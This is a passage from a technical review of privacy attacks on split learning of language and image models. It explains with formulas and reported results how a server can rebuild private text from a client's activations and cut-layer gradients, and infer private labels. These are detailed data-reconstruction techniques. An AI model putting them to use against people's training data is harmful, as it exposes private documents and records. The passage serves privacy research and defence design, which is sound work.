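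The rule also requires both observers to be watching the same protocol. Chen and colleagues' server receives activations straight from the head, while a SALT server receives them after the adapter has changed them. An attack that succeeds on the first system is worth testing on the second, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

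## Can inputs be rebuilt from the activations alone?

A server with a copy of the head can rebuild most of a short text from the activations. In recent tests on language models with no added protection, attackers who saw only the activations usually recovered more than 90% of the tokens when the cut came early in the model. Deeper cuts, longer documents and an unknown adapter all make the attack harder, but how much harder depends on the attacker's method.

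In all these attacks, the server is honest but curious. Below, H is the client's head, x is the private input, and z = H(x) is what the client sends.

### Three ways to recover an input

One method is optimisation. The server starts from a random guess, runs it through its own copy of the head, and adjusts the guess to bring the result closer to z:

x̂ = arg minₓ D(H(x), z)

D is a measure of distance, such as the squared difference. Backpropagation computes each adjustment as it does in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

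Text needs an extra step because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually. *Input Reconstruction Attack against Vertical Federated Large Language Models* (2023) describes the usual solution, in which the server adjusts a list of embedding vectors until the head's output matches z, then replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest.

The server can instead train a decoder, a second network G that turns activations back into inputs. It runs public examples x₁, x₂ and so on through the head and trains G on the results:

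minimise Σᵢ ‖G(H(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖² over the weights of G

For text, the loss would measure how much probability G gives to the correct tokens. The server then applies G to the client's activations. The server has to be able to run the head but doesn't need its weights. The method works less well when the private data don't resemble the public examples.

For language models there is also a token-by-token search. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. The server can therefore try every possible first token, keep the one whose activation matches, and move on to the next position:

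x̂ₜ = arg minᵥ D(Hₜ(x̂₁, …, x̂ₜ₋₁, v), zₜ)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token texts. Searching one position at a time takes at most 320,000 trials.

### What the early attacks had to guess

The early attacks on split learning targeted image classifiers whose first layers the client trained itself. The server didn't know those layers' weights, which changed at every step, so it had no fixed function H to run guessed inputs through.

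Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, assumed that the server knew only the architecture of the client's layers. Their server guesses the weights θ as well as the input, and takes turns adjusting each:

minimise ‖H_θ(x) − z‖² over x and θ

This produced both the inputs and a working copy of the client's layers. In PCAT, an attack from 2023, the server doesn't need to know the client's architecture. *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2025) summarises the method: the server trains a "pseudo-client" to imitate the client's layers, then trains a decoder for the imitation. This requires public data that resemble the client's.

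*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) introduced SDAR, which also trains a stand-in for the client's layers. It adds an adversarial penalty, in which another network learns to tell imitations from the real thing and the attack's networks train to fool it. On CIFAR-10, SDAR produced better images than PCAT at all four cuts tested. Both did worse at deeper cuts, but PCAT's results declined much more. FORA, from *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), trains a substitute client using the activations the server receives and very little prior knowledge. It doesn't use the labels or the server's layers, so it works equally well when the client keeps the labels.

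These attacks must all approximate the client's layers before or while they recover the inputs. The vendor of a closed model already has an exact copy of the frozen head, so it can apply optimisation, a decoder or a search directly.

### How much an unknown adapter helps

Wang and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps the server on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The client fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 4 to 20 photographs of one subject, such as a toy duck. About 400 steps into training, the server ran the optimisation attack. It had the pre-trained weights but not the client's LoRA weights, so it substituted random ones.

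The reconstructed photographs were about as good as those from a server with the client's exact current weights. They were better than UnSplit's, even though Wang and colleagues gave UnSplit a head start with the weights of an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. The evidence for this comparison is sample images rather than a score.

With SALT, the server receives z′ = z + S(z), so it again has two unknowns, the input and the adapter's weights. But unlike the server in UnSplit, it knows the exact head and every gradient the client used to train the adapter.

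The earlier one-weight example shows how the server could use this. The head was H(x) = 2x, and the adapter's weight a started at 0. The client sent 3, the server returned a gradient of −0.25, and the client used a step size of 0.1.

- With a = 0, the correction is zero. The server knows that z = 3 and therefore that x = 1.5.
- It multiplies −0.25 by 3 and by the step size, as the client does, and finds that a has risen to 0.075.
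- The next message is 3.225. Dividing by 1.075 gives z = 3 again. If the client had moved on to a new input, the same division would have revealed that one too.

The server can follow the adapter in this way only if it knows the adapter's design, starting weights and training settings. If the client chose random starting weights and kept them secret, the server's copy would be inexact. But each input the server recovers also gives it the exact z that matches the z′ it received, and it can fit its own adapter to these pairs.

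This argument is mathematical and untested, since Okada and Nishio did not run an attack from the vendor's side. Stable Diffusion with LoRA is only a partial substitute for such a test, because a LoRA module trained for a few hundred steps changes the activations only slightly, whereas SALT's formula does not limit the size of the correction.

Decoders were less successful on Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues trained one on a public set of faces. The faces it rebuilt were blurred and the people hard to recognise, and it did noticeably worse on the duck and a dog.

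They also tested both attacks on brain scans and judged optimisation more effective, because it recovered blurred structures while the decoder's images were mostly black. Yet the decoder had the lower mean squared error, 0.06 compared with 1.71 for optimisation. Brain scans are largely black, which is probably why a nearly black guess scored so well.

### Rebuilding text from GPT-2

In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (October 2026) present an attack on text that combines a very simple decoder with a search. They split GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, after its third or sixth layer. The client trained on 128 passages from Wikipedia, each 32 tokens long. The attacker then tried to rebuild 256 other passages from their activations. It had 32 public passages and the publicly released weights of the client's layers, but not the weights after training.

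1. The attacker runs the public passages through its copy of the head. This gives 1,024 pairs, each with an activation aᵢ and the embedding eᵢ of the token at that position. It fits a linear map W from activations to embeddings by ridge regression, which minimises Σᵢ ‖Waᵢ − eᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖². The λ term penalises large weights, so the map is less likely to pick up quirks of such a small sample.
2. At each position of a private passage, it applies W to the activation and lists the 32 tokens whose embeddings are closest to the result.
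3. It builds the passage from left to right with a beam search, keeping the two best partial texts at each position. It extends both with all 32 candidates, runs the extended texts through its copy of the head, and keeps the two whose activations match best.

The attacker checks only about 2,000 partial texts per passage. Trying all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at every position would take up to 1.6 million checks.

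With the cut after layer 6, the attacker recovered 94.20% of tokens and rebuilt 13.71% of passages exactly. With the cut after layer 3, those figures were 97.39% and 43.13%. At layer 6, an average passage had just under two wrong tokens out of 32, which would rarely hide what the passage was about.

About a quarter of the wrong tokens at layer 6 were at the first position, where the attacker was wrong 47% of the time. In a third of those first-position errors, the attacker had only added a space before the right word or punctuation mark. The map may do worse at the first position because it has only 32 examples of that position.

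Politis and Pappas repeated the attack with the client's trained weights instead of the public ones. At layer 6, token recovery rose only from 94.20% to 94.81%, and whole-document recovery rose from 13.71% to 20.23%. A slightly outdated copy of the head was therefore almost as useful as an exact one, although training on 128 short passages wouldn't have changed the head much.

The public and private passages came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles. A map fitted to them might do worse on contracts or code, but a vendor could run any amount of any kind of text through the head. An attacker who also sees the gradients recovers more, particularly when recovery is scored by whole documents.

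### Why different texts give different activations

A search can find the right text only if no other text gives the same activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this condition almost certainly holds for a standard language model that reads from left to right.

For two different texts, let d(θ) be the squared distance between their final activations when the model has weights θ. The layers consist of smooth operations, so d is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two texts give different activations, so d is not zero everywhere.

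Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the range of possible weights, but it can't flatten it onto such a set. The conclusion therefore holds after any finite number of steps, and it covers every pair of texts up to a given length because there are only finitely many such texts.

Engineers can still build models in which different texts produce the same activations, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The proof also doesn't cover models whose weights are rounded to a few bits, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no two texts with matching activations in the ones they tested.

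The proof does not establish how far apart the activations are. Nikolaou and colleagues measured this on 100,000 texts, or about five billion pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Both distances are small but well above 0.000001, the threshold below which a pair counted as a match.

SipIt, their search algorithm, uses this result to recover text. It goes through the candidates for each position, starting with the ones that gradients suggest, and stops when an activation matches. The guarantee that it will find the exact text has several conditions:

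- The attacker has the activation at every position, not only the last.
- It knows which layer they came from and has the weights up to that layer.
- Any error in an activation is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of two candidate tokens.
- The attacker can go through the whole vocabulary if necessary.

A vendor with a frozen head would usually meet all of these conditions in split learning, because the client has to send the activations for every position. With SALT's adapter, the vendor doesn't meet the third condition unless it can reproduce the adapter's correction closely enough.

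SipIt recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits, SipIt again made no errors and tried only about 270 of the 128,000 possible tokens at each position.

Politis and Pappas reimplemented SipIt and limited it to 128 steps per token, so the guarantee no longer applied. It recovered 98.2% of tokens at layer 3 and 96.7% at layer 6, averaged over the public and trained weights. Their own attack on the activations recovered 97.6% and 94.5% at the same layers.

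### Deeper cuts and larger models

Moving the cut deeper puts more layers between the text and the server. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this protects the text, using a 32-layer version of Llama 2 and 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. The attacker had the model's weights.

Optimising the embeddings directly worked near the start of the model but not deeper in, where the gradients became enormous. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote each embedding as a combination of 4,096 fixed vectors and optimised the amount of each, which stopped the gradients from growing so large. They call this token basis selection. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when the reconstruction misses tokens or adds wrong ones.

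| Cut after layer | Method | Token F1 | Prompts rebuilt exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | direct optimisation | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | direct optimisation | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| 8 | token basis selection | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | token basis selection | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | token basis selection | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | token basis selection | 56.0 | 4.0% |

Token F1 was higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, but layer 24's activations can't contain more information about the text, because the model computes them from layer 16's. An attacker with the layer 16 activations could run the next eight layers and attack the layer 24 activations instead. The lower score at layer 16 therefore comes from the attack method, and a better method might also score higher at the other depths.

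Long inputs didn't stop the attack either. Dong and colleagues rebuilt a 4,112-token medical question from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with an F1 of 86.9. They recovered none of their long prompts exactly, but an inexact copy of a medical history can still reveal the diagnosis.

Fan and colleagues later got better results with a simpler attack. They start from random embeddings, measure distance by the angle between activations, and adjust the embeddings for the whole text at once over 2,000 steps. With the cut after the fifth layer of Qwen3 8B, the attack averaged 99.5% on two measures, the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct and the share of original tokens recovered. On the same test, token basis selection scored 88.3% and a trained decoder scored 43.1%. On shortened prompts, the simple attack matched SipIt in less than a sixth of the time.

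Larger models gave no extra protection. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, Fan and colleagues recovered between 98% and 99.9% of the original tokens. In the Falcon3 family, the share recovered rose with model size, from 92% to 99%. Five layers are a smaller fraction of a larger model, so these results don't show what would happen if the client ran the same proportion of each model's layers.

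To study depth, Fan and colleagues moved the cut in Qwen3 0.6B from the second layer to the seventh. They recovered 98.9% of the tokens in general questions at the second layer and 69.8% at the seventh. But the client also set half of the activations to zero in this test, because the attack was otherwise too accurate to show a trend, so the drop reflects both depth and the missing activations.

They suggest that inversion is easy because many layers don't magnify small errors when an attacker works backwards through them. To check this, they removed layers one at a time and repeated the attack. Removing a layer that magnifies errors should make reconstruction easier, so a layer's error magnification should correlate positively with the ease of reconstruction without it. They report negative correlations, from −0.59 to −0.81, so the check does not support the explanation as they describe it.

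The attack took an average of 7.2 minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card. Fan and colleagues estimate 40 seconds for a 100-token prompt, but their timing per token gives nearly seven minutes, so the estimate seems to be too low by a factor of ten. At the slower speed, a vendor could still decode a few thousand short examples in a few weeks on one card, or much sooner on several.

With Stable Diffusion, a deeper cut can even help the attacker. The model's later layers need the outputs of earlier ones, so a client that runs more layers also has to send more of those outputs. When Wang and colleagues moved the cut deeper, reconstructing the inputs by optimisation produced clearer images, but a trained decoder produced more distorted ones.

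### Why Yao and Li found the opposite

Yao and Li, in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?* (2024), conclude that split learning can protect the text. They adapted UnSplit to language models by recovering embeddings first and starting from the pre-trained weights. With one of GPT-2's layers on the client, the attack recovered 82.57% of tokens in the first training step. It recovered 0.4% in the second step, after the client had updated its layers once. On five larger models, it recovered 12% to 44% in the first step and less than 3% in the second.

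Their experiment differs from the later ones in several ways that favour the client.

| | Yao and Li | Politis and Pappas | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's copy of the head | pre-trained weights, which the attack then alters | public or trained weights, fixed | exact weights, fixed |
| Client's head during the attack | still in training | training finished | not in training |
| Length of input | 1,024 tokens | 32 tokens | 36 or 112 tokens on average |
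| Public text for the attacker | none | 32 passages | none |

The client's head also used dropout, which sets some values to zero at random during training so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. The same text therefore gives different activations each time, and the server can't reproduce the random choices. When Yao and Li turned dropout off, the attack recovered more than 80% of GPT-2's tokens in the second step.

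Input length mattered just as much. In the second step, the attack recovered more than 80% of tokens from GPT-2 inputs of 128 tokens, but less than 1% from inputs of 256. This sudden drop suggests that the optimisation failed, not that the activations had lost the information. Dong and colleagues' result with 4,112 tokens shows that another method can handle much longer inputs, at least when it has the exact weights.

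UnSplit also makes the text harder to recover when the server already has nearly correct weights. Because it adjusts the weights as well as the text, it can match the activations by changing the weights while the text is still wrong. Politis and Pappas kept the public weights fixed and recovered over 94% of tokens, even though those weights were slightly out of date.

Yao and Li offer two further explanations that are less convincing. The first is that the server's copy lacks the averages that the client's normalisation layers collect during training. But standard layer normalisation calculates its averages afresh from each token's values, so a copy with the right weights would calculate the same averages. The second is that different inputs can give the same activations. That may be true of arbitrary embedding vectors, but the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues almost rules it out for actual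 text.

They didn't test trained decoders, arguing that a server wouldn't have data similar to the client's, and that if it did, the privacy would already be lost. But Politis and Pappas fitted the map with 32 passages, which shows that an attacker may need little text. Knowing some Wikipedia articles was enough, even though it doesn't reveal the content of others.

The vendor of a closed model is in a stronger position than Yao and Li's server. The head doesn't change after the first step, so the vendor has no reason to adjust the weights of its copy. The vendor also supplies the head's software and can omit dropout, which a frozen head doesn't need. Yao and Li's closest test froze the original weights of OPT, an open model from Meta, and trained only LoRA modules. With the original model's dropout turned off, the attack recovered more than half of the tokens in the second step, even though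 the server didn't know the LoRA weights.

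## What do the gradients add to the reconstruction of inputs?

Gradients add little when the attacker can read the activations clearly, because the activations alone reveal most of the input. In the best-controlled test, on GPT-2, gradients raised token recovery only from 94% to 97%, but this nearly tripled the number of passages rebuilt without a mistake. Gradients add much more when noise obscures the activations.

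### Gradients of weights and gradients at the cut

Most research on recovering data from gradients concerns weight gradients, which split learning doesn't normally send. The client computes weight gradients for its own adapter and keeps them, so the only gradient that crosses the network is the one at the cut.

In the small network from the first section, the client had the input 3, received −2 from the server, and multiplied the two to get −6, the gradient for its weight. The server already had the −2, so if the client had also sent the −6, the server could have divided −6 by −2 to recover the private input without having the client's weight.

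In a real layer, let yᵢ be the input at token i and δᵢ the gradient at the layer's output. The gradient for the weight matrix W is then:

∂L/∂W = Σᵢ yᵢᵀ δᵢ

This sum contains the layer's input for every token in the batch, all mixed together. Several well-known attacks try to separate them:

- Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG, 2019) starts with a random input and label and computes the weight gradient they would produce. It then adjusts both until that gradient matches the real one.
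- TAG (2021) adapts this to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.
- LAMP (2022) adds a language model that steers the guesses towards natural text. It also tries reordering the tokens, because an attack on a sum over tokens can find the right words in the wrong order.
- DAGER (2024) doesn't adjust a guess at all. It tests every token in the vocabulary at every position and keeps those whose embeddings could have gone into the mixture.

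DAGER works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank of the gradient matrix allows. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad* that this is a severe limit with LoRA, whose matrices usually have a rank between 1 and 64. A batch of eight 200-token sequences has 1,600 tokens. Their attack avoids the limit, but only by having the server tamper with the model. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) adds that most earlier attacks assume the clients train every weight, which means much less is known about adapters.

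These attacks become relevant to split learning when several clients train a shared adapter and pool their updates. A vendor that saw one client's update would then have both kinds of gradient. If SALT's adapter were a single matrix, the update would give the vendor linear equations in which only the head's outputs are unknown, because the vendor computed every δᵢ itself. The vendor could normally solve them if the batch had fewer tokens than each activation has numbers, even if the client kept the adapter secret.

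### Why a next-token gradient carries text

The gradient at the cut can reveal text even without weight gradients, because a language model's loss depends on the next token. This is easiest to see at the end of the model.

Let h be the last hidden state at one position, the vector from which the model predicts the next token. The output layer stores a vector uₖ for each token k, called its output embedding, and gives the token the score sₖ = uₖ · h. It turns the scores into probabilities:

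pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If the true next token is t, the loss is:

L = −ln pₜ = ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − sₜ

The derivative of L with respect to sₖ is pₖ for every wrong token and pₜ − 1 for the right one. Each score changes with h at the rate uₖ, so the chain rule gives:

∂L/∂h = Σₖ pₖuₖ − uₜ

The gradient is therefore the probability-weighted average of all the output embeddings, minus the embedding of the true next token. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) derive the same result in *Backward Lens* and note that the true token's embedding dominates the gradient.

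For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens with two-number embeddings: "contract" is (1, 0), "invoice" is (0, 1) and "lunch" is (−1, 0). The model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the true next token is "contract". The average of the embeddings, weighted by probability, is (−0.1, 0.5), and subtracting the embedding of "contract" gives the gradient, (−1.1, 0.5). An attacker reverses the signs to get (1.1, −0.5) and looks for the embedding that points most nearly the same way, which is "contract", even though the model gave "invoice" a higher probability.

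The gradient can also be written as −(1 − pₜ)(uₜ − m), where pₜ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, uₜ is that token's embedding, and m is the weighted average of the wrong tokens' embeddings. As pₜ rises, the gradient gets shorter, but its direction still depends on uₜ. An attacker who compares only directions can therefore use quite small gradients.

In a U-shaped split whose tail is just the output layer, the client sends this gradient to the server. The vendor of a closed model knows every uₖ and has computed h, so it can calculate the weighted average and subtract the gradient to get the embedding of the next token, without any search or training. Repeating this at each position recovers the whole text except the first token, which no earlier position predicts.

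### What the other layers do to the signal

Between the output layer and an earlier cut, the gradient passes back through the model's blocks. Each block adds a correction F to its input instead of replacing it, so its output is h + F(h). If g is the gradient at the block's output, the gradient at its input is:

g + (∂F/∂h)ᵀ g

The first term is the original signal, unchanged. Katz and colleagues use this to explain how the gradient from the end of the model reaches all the earlier layers. The second term differs from block to block, and the signal becomes harder to read as these terms build up. Each block also contains attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. A token's activation therefore affects the predictions at later positions, and its gradient contains traces of several later tokens as well as the next one.

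Politis and Pappas measured the effect on GPT-2 small with a simple attack that uses only gradients. At each position, the attack picks the token whose embedding best matches the reversed gradient at the previous position. It recovered 50% of tokens when the model was cut after layer 6, and 24% when it was cut after layer 3, where the gradient had passed back through three more blocks. A deeper cut makes tokens easier to recover from gradients, even though it makes them harder to recover from activations.

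GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for its input and output, so an attacker with the client's first layers already has the table needed for this attack. Llama 2 uses separate tables, so an outsider would also need the output table. A vendor would already have it.

Adding layers to the client's tail might not protect the text from the vendor of a frozen model. The gradient at the last position depends only on the last label, so the vendor could try every token there and keep the one that reproduces the gradient. It could then move back one position, where the gradient depends on only one label that is still unknown. This is the token-by-token search from the previous section, run from right to left. The argument is mathematical, and in the closest experiments the server had slightly outdated weights instead of exact ones.

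### BiSR uses both messages

Chen and colleagues ran those experiments in 2024. Their attack, BiSR (bidirectional semi-white-box reconstruction), targets a U-shaped split in which the client fine-tunes its head and tail, and the server has only the pre-trained weights of both.

The attack relies on fine-tuning changing those weights very little, which Chen and colleagues call the "not-too-far" property. To test it, they had the client train its parts of Llama 2 on code for up to 24,000 steps before the split training began. The attack still used the original weights, and its score on the private text rose from 93 to 95 out of 100. It scored 96 against Vicuna, a chat model that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama 2. With a closed model, the head and tail are frozen, so fine-tuning doesn't change their weights.

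BiSR works in three steps:

1. A decoder of the kind described in the previous section, here a small recurrent network trained with the pre-trained head, makes a first guess at the private text from the client's activations.
2. The server treats this guess as a set of probabilities for each label. It runs the trunk's output, which it already has, through the pre-trained tail and computes the gradient those labels would produce. It then adjusts the probabilities to bring that gradient closer to the one the client sent. This takes 18 rounds for Llama 2.
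3. It converts the result into embeddings and adjusts them for 800 rounds so that the pre-trained head's output matches the client's activations.

Steps 2 and 3 can work on the same guess because the labels are the input shifted by one token. The gradient at the cut has a separate row for each position, so it also reveals the order of the tokens. Chen and colleagues found that LAMP, which includes a reordering step, did no better than TAG in this setting.

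They tested GPT-2 large, Llama 2 7B and ChatGLM3 6B on five datasets. Their main score, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that the reconstruction and the original share in the same order. The table gives the 2024 results for Llama 2, with six of its 32 blocks in the head and five in the tail. They trained the decoder on news articles in which the sensitive words had been replaced with similar ones.

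| Private text | Decoder alone | With gradient matching | With activation matching | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, sensitive words only | 95.7 | 96.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Wikipedia | 95.9 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 85.4 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Everyday practical questions | 82.8 | 89.3 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| Code | 65.1 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 92.6 |

The last two columns show what gradients add to an attack that already makes full use of the activations. The gain was 5.7 points for code, which resembles news the least, and less than half a point for Wikipedia. On the other two models, the gain never exceeded one point.

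Gradients helped the attacker much more when the client added noise to its activations. In tests on the practical questions, a decoder trained to cope with noise scored 55 at the weakest noise level, and gradient matching raised this to 76. At the strongest level, which ruined the model's predictions, gradient matching raised the score from 27 to 56. Activation matching made the result worse when there was noise, because it pulled the guess towards the noise. A client that protects only its activations therefore still gives the attacker a good second source of information in the gradients.

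Gradient attacks were stronger when the tail had fewer layers, as the derivation would suggest. They were weaker with larger batches, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the averaging of gradients across a batch. That explanation fits weight gradients, but the gradient at the cut has a separate row for each token, and averaging the loss only rescales that row. Larger batches also weakened an attack that matched activations and used no gradients. The more likely cause is that the attacks had to reconstruct more text in the same number of rounds.

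### How much comes from the gradient itself?

BiSR with both signals runs an extra stage of optimisation, so its results don't fully separate the effect of the gradient from that of the extra optimisation. Politis and Pappas designed their October 2026 experiment to separate the two. It adds gradients to the attack on GPT-2 small described in the previous section. That attack lists 32 candidate tokens for each position and searches among them using their activations.

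The attacker with gradients takes 16 candidates from the activations. The other 16 are the tokens whose embeddings best match the reversed gradient at the previous position. Both attackers check the same number of partial texts. The first position has no gradient before it, so all its candidates come from the activations.

| Cut after layer | Attacker's copy of the head | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Exact passages, activations only | Exact passages, with gradients |
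|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | public weights | 97.39% | 98.29% | 43.13% | 55.51% |
| 3 | trained weights | 97.81% | 98.72% | 51.41% | 66.13% |
| 6 | public weights | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
| 6 | trained weights | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

Politis and Pappas decided in advance that their main test would be the cut after layer 6 with public weights. The gradients added 3.17 percentage points there (95% interval 2.72 to 3.64), which exceeded the two-point threshold they had set.

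The share of passages recovered exactly rose much more than token recovery because an exact passage needs all 32 tokens to be right. If errors were independent, a token recovery of 94.20% would give 0.942³², or about 15% exact passages, and 97.38% would give about 43%. The measured shares, 13.71% and 37.77%, are close to these.

The average also understates how much the gradients help where they are available. Both attackers got the first token wrong in nearly half of the passages, but at the other 31 positions, the gradients removed almost three quarters of the errors. Among passages whose first token was right, the attacker with gradients rebuilt 70% exactly, compared with 26% for the attacker without them.

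Two controls rule out a more varied list of candidates as the explanation for the gain. The attacker recovered 93.91% of tokens when Politis and Pappas gave it the gradient of a different passage, and 93.89% when they replaced the gradient's candidates with random tokens. Both results are slightly below the 94.20% recovered from activations alone, because the useless candidates took up half the list.

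Blurring the gradients that the attacker saw made little difference:

| Gradient seen by the attacker | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| exact | 97.38% |
| rounded to eight bits | 97.33% |
| with noise at 0.1 times its typical size | 97.31% |
| with noise equal to its typical size | 96.83% |
| rounded to four bits | 96.38% |

Adding noise as large as the gradient still left most of the gain, probably because the attack needs only a rough direction. Random noise spread over 768 numbers rarely points towards any particular embedding, and the right token only has to be among the 16 that match best. The attack then uses the activations to pick it out. These tests added noise only to the gradients the attacker saw, not to those used in training, so they don't show how much the same noise would harm training if it were used as a defence.

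How much gradients help also depends on how the attack uses them. In their companion paper, Politis and Pappas adapted BiSR, which uses both activations and gradients, to a single cut and ran it on the same passages. With public weights at layer 6, it recovered 93.21% of tokens, fewer than their own attack recovered from activations alone. With the trained weights, it recovered 98.25%, about as many as their attack did with gradients. BiSR tries to match the client's messages exactly, so an outdated copy of the head may reduce its accuracy more.

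The attacker in these experiments observes the cut and has a copy of the head. It has neither the server's layers nor the labels, so the results don't measure what a vendor can recover. A vendor using SALT already has the text from the labels. In a U-shaped split, the vendor lacks the labels but knows every layer and receives the gradient close to the output, where the text is easiest to read, so it should recover more than this attacker.

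The figures are more likely to overstate what an outsider could recover, because GPT-2's weights are public and those of a closed model's head are not. Each attack used a single set of gradients from a finished model. Real training would send new gradients for the same text in every epoch, and Politis and Pappas did not test an attacker who combines them.

### Gradients that gave away the decoys

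Gradients can also break a defence without revealing any words, as in the decoy system that Politis and Pappas examined in September 2026. That system trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in a U-shaped split.

To protect its activations, the client compressed each one to 64 numbers, rotated and shuffled these numbers with fresh random keys, and added noise. It then mixed in the decoys, which were rows from earlier training batches. The designers tested how many tokens an attacker could recover from these messages. The system passed, because the attacker recovered about as many as it would by guessing the most common token every time.

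That check didn't include the gradient the client sent later in the same step. The decoys' gradients were exactly zero, which revealed the real rows in all 4,096 messages of each run.

This exposed very little text, so the rest of the protection was still working. Across the nine runs, an attack on the gradients found about 0.9 more tokens per hundred than constant guessing. Most of that was already available from the activations once the attacker knew which rows to read, and the gradients added only between zero and 0.64 tokens per hundred.

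The first version of the system was also not worth using, because its protection raised the loss by about 0.92, well over the designers' limit of 0.35. Politis and Pappas therefore repeated the test with four layers on the server instead of eleven, which brought the increase within the limit, and the zeros still marked every real row.

To repair the leak in this smaller version, the client treated the gradients like the activations. It limited the length of each row to 0.01 and added random noise to every row, so no row was exactly zero. After that, zeros did not identify the real rows in any of the 1,024 messages, and the other attacks did no better than guessing. The repair raised the loss by about 0.01, which means the probability the model gave the right token was about 1% lower on average.

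That is a small drawback, but the evidence comes from three short runs of 2,000 steps each. Politis and Pappas did not test the repair on the eleven-layer version or against a server that combines messages from many steps. Real rows also still contain a gradient plus noise, so they should be slightly longer than decoys on average. A server could use row length to guess which rows are real more accurately than chance, and they don't list this attack.

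## Can private labels be read from the gradients?

In most tests, private labels could be read from the gradients. The gradient that crosses the cut depends directly on the label, and attackers have used it to sort examples by label without knowing anything about the layers that produced it. Some defences hide the labels well in a single message, but there is much less evidence that they do so over a whole training run.

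The possible attacker is whichever party handles the gradients but doesn't have the labels:

| Arrangement | Who has the labels | Who might infer them |
|---|---|---|
| SALT, client sends the labels | both | nobody |
| SALT, server already has the labels | server | client |
| U-shaped split | client | server |
| Remote backbone | client | server |

When a language model learns to predict the next token, the labels are the text itself, so label inference recovers the document, as the previous section described. If the client trains only on the answers to questions, the gradients at the output reveal the answers. The attacks below matter when the label is a separate fact, such as whether a customer repaid a loan, because a vendor could read every input and still not know the label.

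### Two classes

Let y be 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The model computes a score ℓ, called the logit, and converts it into the probability that the example is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

The loss is −ln p for a positive example and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one. As ℓ changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), so the derivative of the loss with respect to ℓ is p − 1 for a positive example and p for a negative one. Both are equal to p − y. If z is the activation at the cut, the chain rule gives:

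∂L/∂z = (p − y) · ∂ℓ/∂z

The label affects only p − y, which is negative for every positive example and positive for every negative one.

Suppose that p is 0.05 and ∂ℓ/∂z is (0.4, 0.2). A negative example gives the gradient (0.02, 0.01). A positive example gives (−0.38, −0.19), which is 19 times as long and points the opposite way.

*Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes two attacks, one based on the difference in gradient length and the other on the difference in direction. In the main example, a media platform knows what its users watch, and an advertiser knows which of them bought something. The platform runs the model's first layers. The advertiser runs the rest and returns the gradients, which the platform uses to try to work out who bought something.

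The norm attack ranks examples by the length of their gradients and guesses that those with the longest gradients are positive. It works when the model is less sure about positive examples than about negative ones. This is common in advertising, because even interested users often don't buy. If the predicted probability p were 0.5 for every example, positive and negative examples would have gradients of similar length and the attack would fail.

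The direction attack compares the angles between gradients. If ∂ℓ/∂z points roughly the same way for every example, two gradients form an acute angle when their examples share a label and an obtuse angle when they don't. This divides the examples into two groups, and an attacker who knows that positives are rare can assume the smaller group is positive.

When the advertiser runs only an output layer, ∂ℓ/∂z is the same for every example, so all the gradients lie on one line. For deeper networks, Li and colleagues attribute the acute angles to activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. These functions don't guarantee acute angles, because the weights can still be negative. Li and colleagues also measured the angles and found them acute, which is better evidence.

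They scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. On Criteo, a set of advertising records, the norm attack scored above 0.9 in measurements over the first 500 training steps, and the direction attack scored 1 when given the gradient of one known positive example. Both attacks also scored close to 1 on images of skin lesions, even when the attacker used gradients from the first layer of its part of the model instead of those at the cut.

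### More classes and less information

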